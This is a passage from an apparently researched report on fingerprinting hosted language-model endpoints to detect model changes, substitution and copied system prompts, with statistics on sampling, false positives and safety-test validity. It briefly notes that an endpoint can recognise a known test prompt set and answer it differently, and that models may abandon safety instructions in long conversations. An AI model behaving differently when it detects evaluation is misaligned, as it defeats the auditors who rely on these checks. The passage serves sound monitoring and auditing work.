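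A provider can have a high ratio for months without a change event. Project VAIL's *Introducing Stability Arena and The Seven Metrics of Model Hosting* similarly distinguishes stability (consistency over time) from fidelity (agreement with the developer's own version). The ratio measures fidelity only if most providers serve the model correctly.

VAIL has a commercial interest in these results. Leshin and three colleagues presented the system as a conference demonstration in May 2026, and three of the four work at VAIL. Its chief executive, Shah, promotes behavioural fingerprints as a way to verify which model is running, for instance in an interview for Resilient Cyber's *You Can't Trust What You Can't Verify*. In its launch post for Stability Arena, VAIL argues that companies should not evaluate their own work. The same principle applies to VAIL's monitor, but outsiders can't fully repeat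 the tests without the prompts, which the paper does not include.

### Why an unchanged model varies

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

A language model computes many such sums. Kernels, the small programs that compute them on a graphics processor, often choose the order of addition based on the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab explains that in a large batch, each of the processor's cores can work through whole sums alone. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split one sum among several cores and add the partial results at the end. A user's logits therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. The server gives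 the same outputs whenever it receives the same set of requests, but each user controls only a few of those requests.

Kernels that use the same order for every batch size remove this effect, though other parts of the server can still cause variation. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the serving software also determines how to split long prompts, which stored results to reuse, and whether to calculate several possible next tokens at once, all of which can change what the kernels receive. Tests in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) show that software can control the variation. The ordinary mode produced 18 different outputs in one test of 50 trials, while the deterministic mode produced only one output in every test.

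Making outputs reproducible slows the service. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, 1,000 responses took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant matrix multiplication could be up to 36 times slower, and proposes filling every batch to a fixed size instead. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this slowdown may explain why companies use deterministic processing mostly for debugging and verification.

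### A change or constant instability

Whether this variation triggers a change event depends on its size relative to the sampling noise. At Moonshot's commercial endpoint, it stayed below the noise with 800 requests per fingerprint. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that, at other endpoints, routing and load can make it hard to distinguish a change from the normal behavior of an endpoint that is "always somewhat unstable".

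The rule for replacing the baseline can make constant instability look like a long series of changes. Suppose a provider has two groups of machines with clearly different outputs, and each fingerprint comes from one group at random. Whenever a fingerprint comes from a different group than the baseline did, the monitor records an event and makes that fingerprint the new baseline. About half of all fingerprints would trigger an event, although neither group ever changed. With ten such groups, the share would be 90%, close to what the monitor found at DeepInfra.

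Leshin and colleagues suggest judging an endpoint by the number of change events or by their share of all fingerprints. These figures can't distinguish frequent updates from random routing, but the stored fingerprints can help. If the endpoint keeps returning to the same few states, routing is more likely, because an update normally replaces the old state permanently.

An observer can also measure an endpoint's normal variation before monitoring starts by taking several baseline fingerprints at different times of the day and week. The monitor would then flag a new fingerprint only if it differs from these baselines more than they usually differ from one another. It would miss changes smaller than the normal variation, but the endpoint's users already have to cope with differences of that size.

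## What the fingerprint shows about behaviour and what it misses

A change event is evidence that an endpoint's responses to a fixed list of prompts have changed. Users and auditors usually also want to know whether the provider has replaced the model, what caused the change, or whether the service has become worse. A fingerprint directly tests only whether the outputs differ, so the other claims in the table need additional evidence.

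| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The outputs differ | A comparison of two fingerprints made with the same prompts and settings |
| The model differs | The same comparison, plus evidence against a change in the system prompt, template, sampling settings or serving software |
| A particular cause explains the difference | The provider's confirmation, or an experiment in which the suspected change alone reproduces the difference |
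| The behaviour is better or worse | Responses scored against a stated standard, on prompts that matter for the intended use |

### When the same model gives different outputs

An experiment in *AgentProv* shows that an auditor can easily mistake a change in outputs for a change of model. The researchers added only a system message to five small open-weight models, leaving the weights and sampling settings unchanged. The message was a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. They then compared each version with the same model without a system message. The table shows how many of the five models each test reported as different.

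| Test | Single space | Short sentence | Long prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 of 15 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 of 15 |
| LLMmap, adapted to compare two samples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 of 15 |
| AgentProv (choice of tools) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 15 |

All of these results count as false positives in the paper because the weights were the same. That is fair if the auditor concludes from them that the provider has substituted another model. But model equality testing compares distributions of completions, which a system message can change, so the results correctly show that the outputs differed.

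Hidden system messages seem to be common. An auditor can look for them by comparing the number of input tokens a provider reports with the number the model's official template should produce. On the reselling platform OpenRouter, 44% of 75 endpoints deviated from the expected number. Of nine endpoints tested in more detail, five had extra tokens. Model equality testing accepted only one of the nine, while AgentProv accepted seven. Nobody outside the providers knows the true configurations, so some of AgentProv's acceptances could be missed substitutions.

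Token counts can also suggest a cause. One Llama endpoint had 25 extra tokens, and all three tests applied to it detected a difference. A hidden prompt could explain this, either alone or combined with altered weights. If the prompt were the only cause, the difference should disappear once the auditor learned the hidden text and added it to a trusted copy of the model. Any remaining difference would point to another cause, such as quantization or server load. For a closed model, often only the provider can confirm the cause, as Parasail did when it confirmed its change of hardware.

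Knowing the cause of a change still doesn't show whether the change is good. If refusals of one prompt rise from 20% to 60%, that is an improvement when the prompt asks how to break into a house and a fault when it asks how to chop an onion. The distance between the fingerprints is the same either way. The maps of many models could predict toxicity and benchmark scores only because someone had already scored the reference models.

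### How much a system prompt changes

*Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* measures the effect of system prompts on a larger scale, to detect copied ones. The researchers used four commercial models, from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and 250 questions from each of eight benchmarks. For each benchmark they wrote an original system prompt, a paraphrase that stood in for a stolen copy, and an unrelated prompt for a different task in the same field. The prompt's owner records the fingerprint on one model, and the suspected copy runs on the same model or another. The researchers tested every such pairing on every benchmark, which gave 128 combinations. With three responses per question and prompt, these produced 288,000 responses.

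The study's summary states that the choice of prompt explains 24.4% of output variance. More exactly, the researchers calculated how similar the embedded outputs were and measured what share of the variation in these similarity scores came from differences between the prompts:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between the prompts' average scores}}{\text{total variation in the scores}}.$$

The 24.4% is an average over seven benchmarks. The researchers left out the eighth, on legal contracts, because a loading error had paired its system prompts with the wrong questions. The share was 42.9% for school mathematics problems, where a prompt can change how the model lays out its reasoning, and only 1.7% for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. A fingerprint built from factual questions with standard answers may therefore barely reflect the instructions the model is following.

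To look for a copy, the owner averages the embedded responses to each question and calculates

$$\delta = \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{suspect}}) - \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{unrelated}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the average under the original prompt. A positive $\delta$ means that the suspect's responses are more like the original's than the unrelated prompt's responses are.

#### What the AUC measures

The study reports its results as AUCs, the measure used earlier for border inputs. Here the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen other case, with ties counting half:

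$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr(S_{\text{copy}} > S_{\text{other}}) + \tfrac12 \Pr(S_{\text{copy}} = S_{\text{other}}).$$

If three copies score 0.12, 0.08 and 0.02 and three other cases score 0.05, 0.01 and −0.03, there are nine ways to pair a copy with another case. The copy scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the other cases tend to score higher than the copies. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't show how many false accusations a particular decision rule would produce.

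The average AUC was 0.876 when the original and the copy ran on the same model. It was 0.725 when they ran on different models, ranging from 0.845 when the suspected copy ran on Claude to 0.665 when it ran on Qwen. For short answers about the sentiment of a text, one combination of models had an AUC of 0.239, which means the copy's responses usually looked less like the original's than responses from an unrelated prompt did.

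These AUCs compare scores for single questions. To judge a whole service, the study proposes sending 25 questions and declaring the service a copy if $\delta$ is positive for more than half of them. It calculates that this rule would detect over 99.9% of copies, because 78.6% of the individual scores for copies were positive. The calculation covers only copies. If the scores for other services are equally likely to be positive or negative, as the study's assumption of an average near zero suggests, the rule would wrongly label half of those services as copies. If the questions were independent, requiring at least 18 positive scores out of 25 would reduce this to 2.2% and still detect about 85% of copies.

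The unrelated prompts specify a different task from the original, so the study does not show what would happen with two prompts written independently for the same task. An independently written prompt for the same medical task might well resemble the original more than a prompt for another medical task does. A match would then show that the two services behave alike, but not that one had copied the other.

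#### A change of tone

The fingerprint survived paraphrasing of the system prompt, with AUCs of at least 0.889 even after a complete rewrite. But adding a short instruction to use a formal academic tone lowered the AUC on MNLI from 0.978 to 0.547, close to chance. In MNLI, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On MMLU, the same instruction left the AUC almost unchanged, at 0.863 compared with 0.855.

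This test used only Claude and 50 questions per benchmark, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop plausibly occurs because a short answer contains little besides the judgment and its wording, so the wording makes up a large part of the embedding. The study reports no accuracy for these answers, so the model may have made the same judgments in a more formal style. An observer who saw only the distances could easily have mistaken the change of tone for a different task.

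### Fine-tuning, quantization and retrieval

Shao and colleagues created the LeafBench benchmark to test whether fingerprints can recognise a model after someone has modified it. It contains 149 versions of seven base models and covers 13 kinds of modification. Some, such as fine-tuning, quantization and merging with another model, change the weights. Others don't, such as adding a system prompt or using retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. A fingerprinting method does well if the fingerprints of modified models resemble their source's fingerprint more than those of unrelated models do.

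The table gives the AUCs of four methods. The first averages the sentence embeddings of a model's responses. It is the closest to an output fingerprint, although it discards the spread of the responses. TRAP has an advantage over the others because it also uses the source model's weights.

| Method | After fine-tuning | After quantization | With retrieval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged sentence embeddings | 0.542 | 0.534 | 0.568 | 0.581 |
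| LLMmap | 0.535 | 0.551 | 0.696 | 0.632 |
| Model equality testing | 0.505 | 0.589 | 0.699 | 0.654 |
| TRAP | 0.619 | 0.743 | 0.697 | 0.712 |

By contrast, two methods that compare model weights scored 0.994 and 0.995 overall. Shao and colleagues conclude that black-box methods are not yet reliable enough for practical copyright audits.

Averaged embeddings scored only 0.631 even for instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow instructions), so most of the weakness was there before any further modification. The low scores therefore do not mean that quantization erases a model's fingerprint. Part of the weakness comes from the choice of source. The AUC was 0.751 when the source was an instruction-tuned Mistral model, but only 0.323 when it was the original Mistral base model. Base models only continue a text, and Shao and colleagues suggest that these models' responses are too random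 and varied to give a clear signal.

LeafBench also tests for ancestry, so a fingerprint fails if it no longer matches a quantized copy to its source, even though that mismatch may be what a monitor needs to detect the change. The scores in the table are therefore compatible with Leshin and colleagues' result, in which their monitor flagged 8-bit quantization at the next fingerprint.

#### Results since LeafBench

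Newer methods do better on the same benchmark by measuring how a model's responses change when the prompt changes slightly. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) replaces a few words in a prompt with similar ones and estimates how strongly the response's embedding depends on the prompt's. It reached an AUC of 0.720 with ten prompts and 20 samples per prompt, but only 0.607 with one sample per prompt, so much of its success came from repeated sampling.

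Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) raised the AUC to 0.776 in *SetPrint*, also with 200 requests per model. They use four code-completion prompts and four misspelt versions of each. For every misspelling, they calculate the direction in which the average embedded response moves, then subtract the average of all 16 movements. If one model derives from the other, the same misspelling should move both models' average responses in similar directions. The AUC dropped to 0.494 when they shuffled one model's movements so that the misspellings no longer matched, which supports this explanation.

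When set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated models as derived, SetPrint detects 40.3% of derived models. A rival method with a trained classifier has a higher AUC, 0.806, but detects only 29.2% at the same false-positive rate. For anyone who wants to avoid false accusations, this detection rate is therefore worth checking alongside the AUC.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports a much higher rate. Its black-box test detected over 81.2% of models derived through further training or quantization, with fewer than 1.5% false positives. Those results do not cover retrieval. We also can't tell how much of the difference comes from the method without testing both methods on the same models.

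### When two fingerprints match

Two fingerprints may match because the endpoints serve the same model, because two different models answer these prompts alike, or because the observer took too few samples to notice a difference. Han and colleagues acknowledge that independently developed models can give similar responses, so they do not rely on plain similarity.

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false matches when true matches are rare. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 models, ten of which derive from the source. With SetPrint's figures, the test would flag about four of those ten and ten of the 990 others. Only about four of the 14 flagged models would be true matches, so the auditor would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

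AgentProv shows how much the number of samples matters. It compares all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models, using different numbers of prompts and samples.

| Prompts × samples | Requests per model | Pairs of different models that the test separated |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 5 | 100 | 65.6% |
| 60 × 5 | 300 | 68.6% |
| 30 × 10 | 300 | 95.2% |
| 10 × 25 | 250 | 98.9% |
| 5 × 50 | 250 | 97.5% |
| 20 × 50 | 1,000 | 100% |

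With 20 prompts and five samples per prompt, a pass is weak evidence that two models are the same. Two sets of samples from one model should pass about 95% of the time, but 34% of pairs of different models also passed, so a pass is less than three times as likely if the models are the same than if they differ. With 50 samples per prompt, a pass is far stronger evidence, at least for models as different as these 36.

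The results also fit the earlier calculations about how to divide requests between prompts and repeated samples. With 300 requests, 30 prompts sampled ten times each did much better than 60 prompts sampled five times each. But using only five prompts did slightly worse than using ten, presumably because some pairs of models happened to have the same preferences on so few prompts.

A mixture of models can also pass the test. When GPT-4o-mini answered half the requests in place of GPT-4o, AgentProv's test no longer found a significant difference. AgentProv argues that a dishonest provider's gain is limited because it must serve the genuine model so often, but half of the customers' requests would still go to the cheaper model.

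AgentProv warns that its test does not provide a complete identity certificate and that a failed test does not prove misconduct. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting calibrated confidence for this kind of evidence, so that about 90% of the matches reported with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration is difficult when the true source might not be on the list of candidates, a problem that also affected FLIPS and the recovery of model families from nearest neighbours.

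### Behaviour that the fingerprint doesn't record

The fixed list of prompts leaves out almost everything that users ask. If a provider changes how a model answers questions about medicines, a fingerprint made from random numbers and favourite colours may stay the same. An endpoint can also detect a known prompt set and answer it differently from ordinary requests.

A fingerprint of first tokens can miss a change from refusal to compliance, since "I can't help with that" and "I can explain how to do that" both begin with "I". Prompts that require a one-word verdict on a request avoid this problem, but they don't measure what the model does when a user makes that request.

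#### Long conversations

Most fingerprints use one prompt and one response, but many users have long conversations, where small differences can accumulate. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of abandoning a safety instruction at each turn, independently of the other turns. It will abandon the instruction in about 40% of 50-turn conversations. If an update raises the chance per turn to 2%, that share rises to about 64%. Yet ten samples of a single turn would probably contain no failures either before or after the update.

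In a real conversation, each response becomes part of the input for the next, so later responses depend on earlier ones. A model might behave well in every short test and change only after a user has argued with it for an hour. The reversal in ChatGPT-5's behaviour that Kaplan cites came from tests of long conversations. To monitor such behaviour, an observer could add prompts that already contain a long conversation and fingerprint the next response. This uses more input tokens and covers only the conversations on the list, but the observer doesn't have to simulate a user.

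#### Tool use

A model acting as an agent can call tools to search, send messages or change files. Some services return the structured tool call without any text, so a text fingerprint has nothing to record.

AgentProv instead fingerprints a model by its choice of tools. Each of its 20 prompts makes an ordinary request, such as scheduling a meeting, and offers several tools that would do the job equally well. AgentProv shuffles the order of the tools for every sample and keeps their descriptions similar in length. It records which tool the model calls, or whether the model calls none or makes a malformed call. The fingerprint is the frequency of each outcome on each prompt.

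These preferences vary between models and, as the experiment with system messages showed, often persist when the text around the request changes. They also reflect some changes in training. A version of Qwen3 trained to reason at length was about 14 times as far from the other Qwen3 models as those were from one another. In another test with 12 models, AgentProv still separated every pair after the researchers replaced the tools' names with random ones or reworded their descriptions.

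Because the tools are interchangeable, a model has no practical reason to choose one over another. This makes its choice a good sign of identity, but the choice makes little difference to the user. Neither a changed nor an unchanged fingerprint shows whether the agent has become more dangerous or less careful. An agent could keep preferring the same calendar while it starts to invite the wrong people or stops asking before it deletes an appointment. A test of those behaviours would need to record the arguments of each call, the order of the calls and what the agent does with the results.

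#### Meaning

An embedding can miss an important difference even when the responses are complete. "Take 5 mg twice a day" and "Take 50 mg twice a day" differ by one character, and many embeddings may place them close together. If harmless rewordings of the correct advice lie further apart than these two sentences, the dangerous change will be hard to detect.

Changing the embedding model may not be enough to detect errors of meaning. In the study of system prompts, three embedding models produced AUCs that differed by less than 0.02 on average, but that experiment tested prompt recognition and included no deliberate errors of meaning.

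An observer can test an embedding by editing stored responses. Some edits could reverse the advice, change a dose or remove a warning, and others could change only the tone. If the comparison detects the new tone but not the wrong dose, the observer needs another method for that prompt, such as a rule that extracts the number or a second model that checks the answer.

### Rare responses

Some of the most important responses are too rare to appear in a fingerprint. If a model gives a response with probability $p$, the chance that none of the $r$ samples contains it is $(1-p)^r$, which generalizes the earlier calculation for a dangerous answer given 2% of the time.

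| Probability of the response | Missed by 10 samples | Missed by 100 samples | Missed by 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A fingerprint needs 299 samples of a prompt to have a 95% chance of including a response that the model gives 1% of the time. A response given 0.1% of the time is easier to miss, but a service that received the prompt a million times a day would still give that response about 1,000 times a day.

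A single harmful answer is not enough for a statistical test to detect a change. Suppose the observer codes a harmful answer to one prompt as 1 and any other answer as 0. If the two fingerprints together contain only one harmful answer, the distance between them is the same whichever fingerprint it falls in, so every reshuffle of the answers gives the same distance and the p-value is 1. With five harmful answers, all in the newer fingerprint, the p-value is about 0.06, and with six it is about 0.03. If the update raised the probability of a harmful answer from 0 to 1%, each fingerprint would need about 600 samples of this prompt for a slightly better than even chance of at least six harmful answers in the newer one.

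A monitor can do much better by keeping the full responses and checking each one for harmful content. With ten samples per fingerprint and six fingerprints a day, it collects 420 samples of a prompt in a week. If the harmful answer has a probability of 1%, the chance that it never appears among them is only 1.5%. The monitor already pays for these samples, so the extra cost is for a classifier or a person to read them. But this works only for the kinds of harm the monitor thought to look for and the prompts on its list.

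### Whether earlier safety tests still apply

Suppose a company ran safety tests on an endpoint in March, took a baseline fingerprint the same day, and has detected no change since. It might conclude that the March results still hold.

The best argument for this conclusion holds even if the fingerprint does not cover every dangerous topic. A general update tends to shift responses even on prompts unrelated to its purpose, which is how Gao and colleagues could detect fine-tuning on code with encyclopedia prompts. If there is no alarm, the company therefore has evidence that the model was not updated. If the weights and the rest of the configuration are the same as in March, the model has the same tendencies as it did then, including on prompts that nobody has monitored.

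The strength of this evidence depends on how often the monitor detects an update. Suppose there was a 10% chance of an update since March, the monitor would have detected it 90% of the time, and an unchanged endpoint has a 5% chance of a false alarm. After a period without alarms, the probability of an unnoticed update is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.10}{0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 1.2\%.$$

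The monitor has made an update much less likely than the original 10%.

But a provider can also make narrow changes, such as removing a safety filter for one topic or adding a sentence to the system prompt that affects only certain requests. These can invalidate a safety test as thoroughly as a new model can. If the monitor detects 20% of them, the same calculation reduces a 10% chance of such a change only to 8.6%.

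A result of "no significant difference" also doesn't mean that any difference is small. If the company knew that the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of full responses to a prompt was $\varepsilon$, it could conclude that the probability of a harmful response to that prompt had changed by at most $\varepsilon$. But it can only estimate the distance from samples. In the earlier yes/no example, a fingerprint with 80 prompts and ten samples each usually missed the change even when the distance was 0.1 on every prompt. A safety test may depend on much smaller changes, such as a rise in harmful answers from 0.1% to 1%. The guarantee also covers only the prompts on the list, and with first-token vectors it covers only harm that the first token reveals.

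Safety results can also become outdated while the endpoint stays the same. Someone may publish a new way of getting around the model's refusals, or the company may connect the model to its email system. The March tests covered neither situation, and comparing old and new fingerprints would not reveal the added risk.

The company can make its monitoring more relevant by including some of the March safety prompts in the fixed list, sampling them more heavily and scoring the responses for harm. It should repeat the full safety tests after a change event, since the event doesn't show whether the endpoint would still pass. It should also repeat them at regular intervals, even if there has been no change event, and whenever it gives the model new tools or a new group of users.
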